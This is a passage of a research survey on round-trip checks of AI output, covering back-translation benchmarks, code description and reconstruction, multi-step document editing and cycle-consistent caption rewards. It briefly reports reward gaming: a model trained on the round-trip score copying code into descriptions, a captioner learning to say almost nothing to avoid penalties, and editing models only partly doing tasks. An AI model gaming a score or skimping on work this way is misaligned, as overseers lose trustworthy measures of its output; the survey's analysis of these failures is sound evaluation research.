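Correlations with human ratings are much lower for single sentences than for whole systems. Moon and colleagues note that, at the time, even reference-based scores easily reached correlations above 0.9 for systems but only about 0.4 for sentences. Chance errors in the back-translation or the human ratings largely cancel when a system's score is averaged over many sentences, but they fully affect the score for a single sentence.

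Zhuo and colleagues measured how well round-trip scores agreed with human ratings of individual translations from the 2015 to 2021 competitions. They compared the round trip with COMET-QE, a model trained on human ratings to score a translation directly against its source.

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip, BLEU | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Round trip, BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.44 |
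| Round trip, all scores combined | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| COMET-QE | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| COMET-QE and round trip combined | 0.48 | 0.67 |

These are Pearson correlations. A correlation of 0.22 means that the round-trip score accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ratings, and one of 0.44 for about 19%. Some of the remaining variation comes from disagreement among the human raters, which no method could predict. But COMET-QE correlated much better with the same ratings, so this disagreement can't fully explain the low correlations.

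In the last row, adding the round trip to a direct check improved the results by 0.01 and 0.02, so the direct check's score already contained most of the information the round trip could provide. A correlation with overall ratings also does not measure how often the method would catch a particular kind of error, such as a "must" that has become a "should". A sentence with that error can still earn a high rating if it is fluent and otherwise accurate.

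### *Lost in Translation*

With large language models, the argument about round trips shifted from translation systems to general-purpose models, and researchers began using round trips as a benchmark again. Skorobogat and colleagues' benchmark, *Lost in Translation*, has eight chains. In each, the model translates a text through four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and then back into English.

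Grok 4.1 Fast grades the results by listing the differences from the original. Each minor difference deducts 1 point out of 100, each major one 5, and each critical one, such as invented content, 25. A text needs at least 80 points to pass, so one critical error is enough to fail it.

The paper's headline figure is a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and ratings on LMArena, a website where users compare the answers of different models. Two standard multilingual benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of regional knowledge, had correlations of −0.09 and −0.26 with the same ratings. The 0.94 figure comes from simple round trips through seven well-resourced languages, meaning languages with plenty of text for training, and not from the eight chains.

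The correlation also rests on six data points, from three models that each have a version that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. With six items, a rank correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings are identical except for one swapped pair of neighbors. Six of the 720 possible orders agree at least this well, so random scores would produce such a result with probability 0.008. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but three model families are a narrow basis for a general rule. Skorobogat and colleagues present the correlations as indicating the direction of a difference, not as standalone tests.

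LMArena also measures which answers users prefer on any topic, so a model can win votes by being more helpful or better informed rather than by translating better. The correlation suggests that the round trip measures something users value in these languages, but it doesn't show that the intermediate translation was correct when a text came back intact.

The chains produced their clearest result in languages with little training text. The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. For four of the 22 model versions, the table gives the percentage of texts that passed.

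| Model | Three high-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| GLM-5, reasoning | 89.8 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, not reasoning | 89.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, not reasoning | 81.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A drop this large is hard to explain as a series of false alarms, so the models lost the meaning somewhere along the chain. But each text goes through five translation steps, and the score doesn't show which one failed. If every step spoiled one text in ten, only 59% would be intact after all five. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that the chains obscure how well a model handles any single language.

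### *M-GATE* and its human annotators

Burkert and colleagues at the translation company RWS avoid the problem by using one language at a time. In their benchmark, a model translates 100 short English sentences into each of 29 languages, then the same model translates them directly back into English in separate requests. The comparison covers 53 models.

Three language models from different companies rate the results from 1 to 5. For all but the simplest sentences, they also receive a written statement of the meaning that must be preserved. "Raining cats and dogs" can still score 5 if it comes back as "raining heavily".

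The results agree with the collapse in *Lost in Translation*. On the harder half of the sentences, scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 averaged 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian across all models. Scores rose with a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale. Maltese scored about 0.74, far higher than its small share would predict, perhaps because the European Union produces many official translations into it.

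Burkert and colleagues tried 133 candidates in their search for harder sentences. Numbers, dates, idioms and counterfactuals mostly came back nearly intact, or at least appeared to. Models often failed to preserve who had done what, especially in passages about two people of the same gender. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" might return as "the concerns were dismissed". They added 22 harder sentences to the test and removed 22 that nearly always came back right, which makes the benchmark better at distinguishing between models. But a sentence can come back right either because models translate it well or because they reliably repair a bad translation on the way back, and this selection removes both kinds.

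To check the model judges, three professional linguists scored 300 round trips in 12 languages, from German to Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. The linguists' average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with the average scores of the three model judges. The model judges agreed with one another more closely than the linguists did. Agreement was about as good for languages with little training text as for the others.

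This is better evidence for a comparator than Skorobogat and colleagues offer, but it supports only the comparator. The linguists, like the judges, saw only the original English and the returned English, not the translation in between. If a model mistranslated a sentence into Dzongkha and then repaired it on the way back, the linguists and the judges would all give it a 5, which would count as agreement. The level of agreement hardly depended on the language because everyone was comparing English with English.

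Burkert and colleagues state most of these limits. They accept that a model can pass by luck or through errors that cancel, and that a low score doesn't show whether the model failed to write the other language or to read it. They add that an annotator who knew the language might notice faults that disappear in the English. They rely on earlier work to link a good round trip to a good translation, namely Aiken and Park's 2010 ratings and the correlation of 0.94 over six model versions.

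### Do current models reproduce errors or repair them?

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that Somers's objection largely doesn't apply to modern language models. They built a second test of 480 samples by putting 60 sentences through the same eight chains. The sentences contain idioms, words with several meanings, shifts between formal and casual language, physical words used for abstract ideas, and grammar that misleads the reader until late in the sentence. On average, 41% of the samples passed, compared with 53% in the main benchmark. Idioms had the lowest pass rate, at 35%.

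The researchers give two reasons for trusting the method on such cases. First, the models ranked in nearly the same order as before, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95 between the two tests. Second, when the researchers inspected translations by hand, they found that stronger models often kept an awkward or overly literal phrase instead of correcting it. They attribute this to the models following an instruction to translate faithfully.

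A stable ranking can't support the claim. In the invented example at the start, the ranking was perfect even though 70% of the wrong translations passed. If every model in the second test had repaired the same large share of its errors, the rankings would still have matched. At most, a stable ranking suggests that no model repairs far more than the others.

The low pass rates are somewhat better evidence, since a model that repaired every error would have passed nearly every text. Many losses do reach the final English. But we can't tell from the failures how many other errors disappeared, and some of the failures may be false alarms. Burkert and colleagues exclude sentences with misleading grammar from their own test because a translator usually has to settle on one reading, so the back-translation can't recover the original ambiguity even when the translation is faithful.

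The manual inspection addresses the right question, but Skorobogat and colleagues don't report how many translations they read or how many errors survived. They also describe awkward phrasing rather than wrong meaning. A model may preserve a clumsy idiom and still turn "Kim" back into "Kim Jong Un", because the context makes the full name likely. Their instructions tell the model not to add or omit anything, but they also ask for natural, idiomatic language rather than word-for-word translation, which could lead it to smooth out whatever sounds odd.

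Some errors disappear in back-translation even when it follows the text exactly. *M-GATE* includes a separate test in which models judge whether sentences in 30 languages are grammatical. One of its sample sentences is Finnish for "We were supposed to go to Thailand", with the wrong ending on the country's name. A Finnish reader would notice the mistake, but the faulty sentence and the correct one have the same correct English translation.

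A model with a good round-trip score isn't necessarily good at grammar either. Across models, the translation and grammar scores in *M-GATE* had a Pearson correlation of only 0.56. The GPT-5 models were among the best at translation but did poorly on grammar, while Mistral's models were among the weakest at translation but in the upper half on grammar. Linguists chose the grammar sentences to fool models, so the grammar scores understate how well models handle ordinary mistakes.

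To measure how often a back-translator repairs errors of meaning, researchers need to know which errors the translation contained. Bilingual readers could mark the errors in a sample of translations and count how many remain in the English back-translation. Researchers can also plant errors, as Oksanen did in the farm manuals, using a back-translator trained on similar text.

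## Code and documents: running or parsing what comes back

A comparator for translations has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and much of the debate about the method is over how well a formula or a model can do that. Code avoids most of this difficulty because a program can run the same tests on the original and reconstructed functions and check whether they behave alike, even if they share almost no lines.

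A program can similarly check a structured document, such as a recipe, a ledger or a subtitle file, by parsing it into parts and comparing them one by one. Tests and parsers follow fixed rules, so they give the same result every time. But somebody has to write them, and they detect only the kinds of difference their author thought to look for.

### Describing code and writing it again

In the method of Allamanis and colleagues, a description of at most 128 characters takes the place of a stretch of working code, and the reconstructor fills the gap. With N descriptions of a stretch and M reconstructions from each, the score is:

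score(x) = (1 / NM) × Σ sim(x, x′)

The sum runs over all N × M reconstructions. For each one, sim is 1 if the new code passes every test and 0 if it fails any.

One of their examples comes from more-itertools, a library of Python tools for handling sequences. The function goes through a list and passes on only the items that it hasn't met recently. To do so, it keeps a window of the latest items and a count of each. The stretch under test updates the counts when the window is full and its oldest item is about to drop out. Gemini Pro wrote three descriptions:

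- The first explains how to update the count but leaves out the condition that the window must be full. The new code tries to remove an item at the very start, when the window is empty, and fails.
- The second includes the condition, and the new code passes.
- The third describes a different operation. The new code carries it out and fails.

The score is therefore 1/3, and the tests have exposed both an omission and an invention. Even the second description is slightly inaccurate, because it mentions discarding the oldest item, which the original lines only look up. The new code explicitly removes that item, but the result is the same because a full window drops its oldest item automatically. A comparator that required identical text would have raised a false alarm.

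Allamanis and colleagues compared the round-trip score with results on two standard benchmarks to see whether it measures anything useful. HumanEval contains short Python functions, and ARCADE contains data-analysis tasks. Both include human-written descriptions, and models are usually scored by the share of problems they solve from those descriptions on the first attempt. Across seven models, this share and the round-trip score had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 on both benchmarks.

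The rankings also agreed closely. Of the 21 pairs of models, the two measures ordered one pair differently on HumanEval and two on ARCADE. The paper reports Spearman's rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.81, but these are the Kendall's correlations for its table. Spearman's would be 0.96 and 0.93. Model size alone can't explain the agreement, because the scores also separated three versions of PaLM 2 with the same number of parameters.

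However, the benchmarks measure only how well a model writes code, which is the reconstructor's job. The same model wrote the descriptions and reconstructed the code, so a model that codes well would do well on both the benchmarks and the round trip even if its descriptions were mediocre. The correlation supports using the round trip to rank coding models, but it is much weaker evidence that a description with a high score is faithful. In Zhuo and colleagues' translation experiments, the score also seemed to depend most on the last step.

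### What the description contributes

The reconstructor sees the code around the gap, and sometimes that is all it needs. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeat the reconstruction with an empty instruction, "TODO: Implement.", and subtract the result. They call the difference the *forward lift*. If ε stands for the empty instruction, it is:

lift(x) = score(x) − mean of sim(x, R(ε))

The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems that five of the models solved under each condition.

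| Model | Description by a person | Description by the model | Empty instruction | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6 | 18.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 11.0 | 20.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 9.8 | 30.4 |

Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S* have almost the same round-trip score, but with no description at all, Gemini Nano 2 would still have got about four fifths of its score and PaLM 2-S* less than half. A user who looked only at the score would think their descriptions were equally good.

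A small invented example shows how a bad description can pass. This function decides whether a year is a leap year:

```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The % sign gives the remainder of a division. A leap year has to be divisible by 4 and, if it ends a century, also by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The reconstructor receives the first line of the function and a description of the second.

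| Description | New code | Tests on 2023 and 2024 | Test on 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check the year" | full rule, guessed from the name | pass | pass |
| "True if the year is divisible by 4" | divisible by 4 | pass | fail |
| "True if the year is divisible by 4" | full rule, guessed from the name | pass | pass |

The vague description passes because the reconstructor can infer the code from the function's name. The wrong description passes in the second row because the tests cover too few cases, and adding a test for 1900 would expose the error. In the third row, the reconstructor writes the rule it learned in training instead of the one described. No test can find the error in that description, because the reconstructed code is correct.

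The vague description would have a lift of zero, since it adds nothing over the empty instruction. But a complete and accurate description would also have a lift of zero here. Allamanis and colleagues accept that a lift near zero can mean either that the description is uninformative or that the code is too easy to need one. The measure is more informative when averaged over many pieces of code than when used to judge a single description.

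### How thin tests can be

For their larger experiment, Allamanis and colleagues picked stretches of code that the projects' test suites run, then deleted each stretch to see whether any test would fail. For about 40% of the stretches, no test failed, so an empty reconstruction would also have passed.

They discarded these stretches, along with any project that had too few left, and kept 5,961 stretches from 58 projects. This removes the worst cases, but a test that fails when the code is missing may still pass when the code is wrong in some rare situation, such as the year 1900.

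Scores varied widely between projects. Gemini Pro and Gemini Nano 2 did very well on a collection of textbook algorithms and worst on jedi, a tool that analyzes Python code. Textbook algorithms are also the code a reconstructor is most likely to have memorized, so a high score there is the weakest evidence that the description is faithful. Over all projects, the average lift was 21.5 points for Gemini Pro and 7.0 for Gemini Nano 2.

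Allamanis and colleagues suggest generating tests automatically when a project has none. Today, a coding agent would usually do this. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four agents, including Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, on building programs that check whether software meets written specifications. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks.

Some of the agents' checks raised false alarms because they were stricter than the specification. Others missed violations, and most of these still missed them when the researchers supplied test cases proven to expose them. In those cases the agents had written the wrong criterion, so more test inputs would not have helped. A round trip that relies on tests like these loses much of the advantage of using code, because the comparison again depends on a model's interpretation.

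Allamanis and colleagues also warn against training a model on the round-trip score. The generator could copy the code into its description instead of explaining it, and the reconstructor could copy it back out, earning a perfect score. They think this is unlikely in models with ordinary training but expect it could arise naturally in models trained to maximize the score. The 128-character limit on descriptions only partly prevents such copying, since the shortest stretches of code in the larger experiment are 32 characters long.

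### Programs with an exact inverse

IdentityChain (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) repeats the round trip several times. A model writes code from a specification, then a specification from that code, and so on. According to *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026), IdentityChain's main finding is that the code and specifications often look correct separately but contradict each other when combined. Unlike the method of Allamanis and colleagues, IdentityChain needs human-written specifications to start from.

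Maveli and colleagues wanted a stricter test than only checking whether two programs behave alike. Their benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, uses four lossless compression methods, which must return the original text character for character. The simplest, run-length encoding, turns "aaab" into (a, 3), (b, 1).

The model receives a text and a compression program and must work out the result without running the program. There are four tasks because the model may have to compress or decompress, and may receive the code for either direction. If it has to compress a text but sees only the decompressor, it must work backward from that code.

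The researchers tested 15 open-weight models with 1 to 33 billion parameters on 250 texts. The table shows the percentage of texts for which the best model, QwQ-32B, was exactly right in at least one of five attempts.

| Method | Compress, seeing the compressor | Compress, seeing the decompressor | Decompress, seeing the decompressor | Decompress, seeing the compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length encoding | 57.6 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
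| LZW | 18.0 | 18.7 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
| Arithmetic coding | 27.6 | 41.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Huffman coding | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 11.1 |

The benchmark includes the correct answer for each direction, so it can show whether encoding or decoding fails, which a round-trip score alone could not. With arithmetic coding, which turns a whole text into a single number between 0 and 1, decoding mostly fails. With Huffman coding, which gives frequent characters shorter codes, encoding fails completely.

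Maveli and colleagues report that models often succeed at each task separately but fail the round trip, and they conclude that the models hold inconsistent internal representations of the algorithm. Unreliability alone could produce much the same pattern. On single attempts at run-length encoding, QwQ-32B compressed 32% of the texts correctly and decompressed 26%. If success at one task were independent of success at the other, the model would get both right for only about 8% of the texts.

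The researchers then tried to repair the failures by having models review their own answers. In each of two rounds, the model listed the faults in its draft and then either kept it or rewrote it. On arithmetic coding, the first round helped, especially on the tasks that required working backward, and the second added little. The procedure favored the models because it stopped as soon as an answer was right, so a later revision could not spoil it.

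Maveli and colleagues explain that self-review can correct formatting and superficial errors but not a mistaken idea of how the algorithm proceeds. The same model that lost track of the steps also reviews the work, without a result from a real run to check against.

Training on worked examples helped more, but unevenly. After training, QwQ-32B compressed 79% of the test texts with arithmetic coding but decompressed only 31%, and it still compressed none with Huffman coding. The training set had fewer than 100 examples per method, which is too few to support the paper's conclusion that standard training can't overcome the problem. The models are also small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models would do.

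A faithfulness check should use a real program as the reconstructor wherever one exists. A working decompressor makes no mistakes, so if the text comes back different, the compressed version must be wrong. A match doesn't quite prove that the compressed version is correct, though. A run-length decompressor turns both (a, 3) and (a, 2), (a, 1) into "aaa", so a model that compresses badly could pass.

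### Twenty edits to one document

Most documents have no test suite and no program that reverses an edit. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote instructions both for making each edit and for undoing it. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments. Each contains a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five to ten pairs of editing instructions, and related files that the task doesn't require.

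A model works through ten pairs of edits, each starting from the document the previous pair returned. After each pair, a parser for that type of document compares the result with the original. The table shows scores out of 100 for six of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of runs with at least one *critical failure*, a pair of edits that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure |
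|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost an average of 25 points over 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50. Laban and colleagues describe the 25 points as a quarter of the document's content, but the score is weighted. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%, so losing a quarter of the score does not necessarily mean losing a quarter of the text.

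Scores after a single round trip predicted the final scores poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after twenty. When the researchers extended the series to 100 edits for some models, scores kept falling, though more slowly, and GPT 5.4 finished below 60.

The averages also don't show that critical failures account for about 80% of all lost points. Most runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro had none, while a minority lost many points at once. The stronger models made fewer of these large errors and made them later, but they were no better at avoiding small ones.

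Weaker models mainly delete content, which a count of ingredients or entries would reveal. With the best models, most of the damage is to content that is still there but has become wrong, so a reader who skims for gaps would miss it.

Python code was the only field in which most models scored at least 98 after 20 edits, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for such work. Seventeen of the 19 models reached that level in Python, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models also did better on other structured and repetitive formats than on ordinary prose. Laban and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models are strongest in fields where a program can verify answers during training. Part of the difference between fields could also come from the comparators, because each field has its own parser with its own weights.

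Longer documents lowered the scores. GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing the unrelated files raised GPT 5.4's score from 71.5 to 77.8. Edits that reorganize a whole document, such as splitting, merging and sorting into categories, were harder than local changes to the text. In a small trial with pictures, no image model scored above 65 after two edits or much above 30 after twenty, though picture and text scores come from different comparators.

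When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code, the models' final scores fell by an average of 6 points. They had excluded tasks that a short program could solve, and the models mostly kept rewriting the files directly instead of using code.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by the same team, cautions against overinterpreting this result because the tool setup was basic and commercial systems can add verification steps and field-specific software. The note reports a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models, which matches the five best in the original comparison, and under 1% for Python. It also states that the corruption measure does not cover task completion or user satisfaction.

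These figures are for models from March 2026 and earlier. The final score of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, so newer models probably do better.

The losses also depend on asking a model to transform the text. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), models passed information along a six-step chain, re-encoding it at each step under instructions to be faithful. At the end, the strong model had preserved at least 97.3% of the answers to questions about the content in every format tested. The paper concludes that a collapse requires either a weak model or a task that changes the content. However, its comparator is more forgiving than a parser because it detects only damage that affects one of the questions.

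### Did the models do the edits?

To find out how often models avoided the work, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps by whether the editing model had tried to follow the instruction, regardless of the quality of the result. The models tried in 93.8% of the steps, including the 16.7% in which they attempted only part of the task. In 3.0%, they returned the document unchanged, produced nothing, or wrote something unrelated.

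Low scores were rarely due to refusal or shortcuts. Even in round trips that scored below 20, the models attempted 82.3% of the steps, which suggests that low scores reflect real errors.

The same data are less reassuring about high scores. In round trips that scored 98 or more, the document came back intact, but the model only partly carried out 9.5% of the steps. The true share of faulty edits could be higher, because the classification ignored edits that the model attempted in full but got wrong. The classification also relied on GPT 5.4, one of the models under test, although Laban and colleagues found in a small trial that judging whether a model tried is easier than judging whether it succeeded.

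### Parsers and general-purpose comparators

Writing a parser for each of 52 fields is laborious, so Laban and colleagues tested whether an existing comparator could replace the parsers. They measured how well various methods agreed with the parsers' scores on 9,851 reconstructed documents. The best method was to have GPT 5.4 rate from 0 to 100 how closely the original and the reconstruction matched in meaning, and its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the parsers' scores.

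Many of these cases were easy, because a document that has lost half its length is obviously damaged. Among the roughly 4,600 reconstructions whose length was within 20% of the original, the correlation fell to 0.47. Simple counts of shared text reached about 0.40. BERTScore, which worked well for ranking translation systems, scored only 0.28. It processes at most 512 tokens and so ignores most of a long document.

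Methods that counted shared text penalized harmless rewording, while GPT 5.4 and other methods based on language models gave high ratings to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The second fault is worse for a faithfulness check, which is meant to catch those errors.

The comparison treats the parsers as correct, so a low correlation shows that GPT 5.4 and the parsers disagree but doesn't by itself show that GPT 5.4 was wrong. A parser may miss something that a careful reader would notice, and Laban and colleagues acknowledge that such errors go undetected. They tested the parsers by removing parts of documents and found that the score fell in proportion. This shows that the parsers detect missing content, but corrupted content is harder to detect, and the best models now mostly corrupt content instead of deleting it.

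In a second experiment, on code edits, Allamanis and colleagues had models describe a change to a program and then apply it to the old version using only the description. Gemini Nano 2 reproduced the new version exactly in 5.2% of cases and Gemini Pro in 12.9%. Their BLEU scores, which measure shared text, were almost the same, at 72.3 and 73.7, because an edit leaves most of a program unchanged. Exact match separates the models much better, but it rejects any correct edit whose code differs from the actual new version.

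### Finding the step that failed

A failed test proves that the new code behaves differently from the old code on at least one input, but like any other mismatch, it doesn't show which step caused the difference. Laban and colleagues have the same problem with documents because they measure the damage only after every second edit.

One way to separate the steps is to give the reconstructor an output known to be good. In the HumanEval results, DeepSeekCoder solved 75.6% of the problems from descriptions written by people, so about 24% of its reconstructions would fail even with a good description. It solved 40.2% from its own descriptions. The further loss of 35 points is a rough upper estimate of how much its descriptions lowered the score. The estimate is probably too high, because the human descriptions include sample inputs and results, which Allamanis and colleagues did not ask the models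 to write.

This comparison needs descriptions written by people, which the round trip was meant to avoid. But a few dozen would be enough to estimate how often the reconstructor itself causes a failure, and thus how many false alarms to expect. Generating several reconstructions from one description also helps identify the cause. If they all fail in the same way, the description is the likelier cause, unless the reconstructor tends to make that mistake.

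Passing the tests shows only that the two versions agree on the tested inputs, and no general method can prove that two programs agree on all inputs. The tests also don't check any part of a description that doesn't affect the code. If a comment includes the claim that the payroll department uses the leap-year function, the reconstructor will write the same line with or without that claim, so the claim will pass even if it is false.

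A round-trip check on documents can also miss errors, including errors in what the user asked for. When a model splits a ledger into one file per type of expense, it might put a train ticket in the file for office supplies. The second instruction merges all the files by date, so the ticket returns to its place and the ledger matches the original. A direct check would find the mistake before the merge by comparing the type of each expense with the name of its file.

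## Image captions: drawing the picture again from the text

In a round-trip check on a caption, the generator writes the caption from a photograph, a text-to-image model draws a new picture from the caption, and a program scores how closely the picture resembles the photograph. The check relies on likeness because a photograph has no test suite or parser. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (Cui, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to grade captions.

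Most programs that compare the two pictures use *embeddings*. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures with similar content, and the program measures how close the two lists are. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures to text, mainly captures what a picture shows. DreamSim imitates human judgments of how alike two pictures look, and LPIPS mostly compares their structure. All three give a single similarity score for the whole picture. A program can also find the objects in both pictures and compare them one by one, which may show which words in the caption were wrong.

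Researchers have mainly used these scores to train captioning models. Training on a score can improve a model on average even if the score is wrong for many individual captions, so better captions after training don't show that the check would detect an individual error, such as the cat in "A dog and a cat are lying on a sofa."

### How ESREAL traces a mismatch to a word

ESREAL, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, compares objects. For the caption with the invented cat, it would work like this:

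1. SDXL Turbo, a fast text-to-image model, draws the caption. It makes four drawings, since a single one might be unusual.
2. Grounding DINO, a program that locates the part of a picture that matches a phrase, finds the dog, the cat and the sofa in the drawing.
3. The same program looks for those three things in the photograph. It finds no cat, so the word "cat" gets a penalty of −1.
4. CLIP compares the dog in the drawing with the dog in the photograph, and does the same for the sofas. The less alike they are, the larger the penalty on the word.
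5. If the caption contains a word such as "left" or "right", ESREAL connects the two objects with an arrow in each picture and compares the directions of the arrows.

The formulas for the last two steps are:

attribute penalty = (sim − 1) / 2

position penalty = (cos θ − 1) / 2

Here sim is the CLIP similarity of the two regions, which is at most 1, and θ is the angle between the two arrows. Suppose a caption puts the dog to the left of a lamp, but the dog is to the right of it in the photograph. The arrows point in opposite directions, so cos θ is −1 and "left" gets the full penalty of −1.

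In one real example, a caption describes an elderly man with a tennis racket that isn't in the photograph, and "tennis racket" gets −1. In another, the caption puts a fence on the wrong side of a train, and "left" gets −0.8. Faithful words get small penalties too, such as −0.3 for "train" and −0.2 for "fence", because a redrawn train never looks exactly like the real one.

ESREAL's search for invented objects is close to a direct check, because Grounding DINO looks for the caption's words in the original photograph. The drawing only determines which words to look for. If the caption mentions a cat that isn't in the photograph and SDXL Turbo doesn't draw it, ESREAL never searches the photograph for a cat and the object penalty is zero, even though a search of the photograph alone could have caught the error.

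Kim and colleagues used the penalties to train three captioning models. They also rewarded each caption for the CLIP similarity between the two whole pictures. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Model | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of mentioned objects | Share of real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 64% → 43% | 18% → 12% | 45% → 42% |
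| InstructBLIP | 48% → 35% | 16% → 12% | 36% → 34% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 67% → 62% | 20% → 18% | 44% → 44% |

The researchers write that the models also mentioned more of the real objects, but their figures show a small drop for two models and no change for the third. Some of the improvement may come from the models saying less, but that can't easily explain all of it, because the share of mentioned objects that were invented also fell.

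Further experiments with InstructBLIP show that the score needed both the whole-picture reward and the penalties. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read pictures, counted 2.42 errors per caption before training and 1.49 after training with the full score. When the researchers kept only the whole-picture reward, the count fell just slightly, to 2.26, so a single similarity number did little to reduce invented details. When they kept only the penalties, InstructBLIP learned to write as little as possible, because it couldn't be penalized for words it left out.

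In a more direct test of detection, GPT-4 also added errors to human-written captions, and ESREAL scored both versions. The faulty caption got the larger penalty in 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A user has a harder task, because they have no correct version to compare the caption with and no obvious threshold for a suspicious penalty.

Planted errors can also be too easy to spot. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) notes that a language model working without the picture often plants errors that are physically implausible or obvious from the text. In that benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash plants the errors, and the researchers remove every one that GPT-5.2 can spot from the caption alone. The test of ESREAL did not filter out such errors.

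### Ranking captions by their drawings

Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, used the whole-picture score to build training data. Eleven captioning models described about 7,600 photographs. They included older models that write short, inaccurate captions, so that the captions would differ clearly in quality. Stable Diffusion 3 drew a picture from each caption, and DreamSim compared the pictures with the photographs. Of any two captions for the same photograph, the one that produced the closer match counted as preferred. This produced 398,000 pairs without human labels.

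To test the preferences, the researchers compared them with two existing datasets of preferred and rejected captions, using 1,000 pairs from each. The round-trip score agreed with the datasets in 58.6% and 61.2% of pairs, while GPT-4o, used as a judge, agreed in 61.3% and 60.0%. Both methods did better than chance, but each picked the rejected caption in about 40% of pairs.

Bahng and colleagues then trained a small model, CycleReward, on the pairs. It scores a caption directly against a photograph, without drawing anything. Trained on the caption pairs alone, it agreed with the two datasets in 63.9% and 65.6% of cases, more often than the round trip that had supplied its training data. Drawings go wrong in different ways, so some of their errors probably averaged out over so many pairs.

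Training on the pairs also improved a captioning model, Qwen-VL-Chat. Its score on DeCapBench, a test of detailed captions, rose from 26.5 to 30.6, compared with 28.0 after training on preferences from GPT-4V. GPT-4V's preferences helped more on MMHal, which scores answers from 0 to 6 for freedom from hallucination. They raised the score from 2.99 to 3.32, while the round-trip pairs raised it to 3.11. The drawings were apparently better at revealing missing details in a caption than false ones.

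### Training on fresh drawings: CycleCap

Krestenitis and colleagues do without a fixed set of pairs. For each of about 83,000 everyday photographs, the model in training writes eight captions, Stable Diffusion 3 draws them all, and DreamSim scores the drawings. Each caption then gets an *advantage*:

A = (R − R̄) / s

R is the caption's score, and R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the eight captions' scores. Training makes captions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. All drawings for a photograph start from the same random seed, which reduces the effect of chance on the scores.

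The table shows scores before and after training. CompreCap measures how well a caption covers a picture's objects, their attributes and their relations. CapsBench tests whether a language model can answer questions about the picture from the caption alone.

| Model | CompreCap (0–100) | CapsBench (0–100) | MMHal (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 60.2 → 62.5 | 71.9 → 73.4 | 3.29 → 3.36 |
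| Qwen2-VL-2B | 59.4 → 62.1 | 69.7 → 72.1 | 3.63 → 3.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.2 → 62.4 | 69.5 → 73.6 | 3.78 → 4.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.7 → 63.1 | 74.2 → 76.4 | 3.85 → 4.02 |

The gains are small, but every model improved on every test. MMHal has only 96 pictures, so the smallest gains there could be noise. On the photographs Bahng and colleagues used, training with fresh drawings raised the 7B model's CompreCap score by 0.6 points, while training on a sample of their ready-made pairs raised it by less than 0.1.

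Longer captions explain little of the improvement. After training, captions from Qwen2-VL-2B were slightly shorter and those from Qwen2-VL-7B were the same length. But captions from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gained the most on all three tests, were 13% longer.

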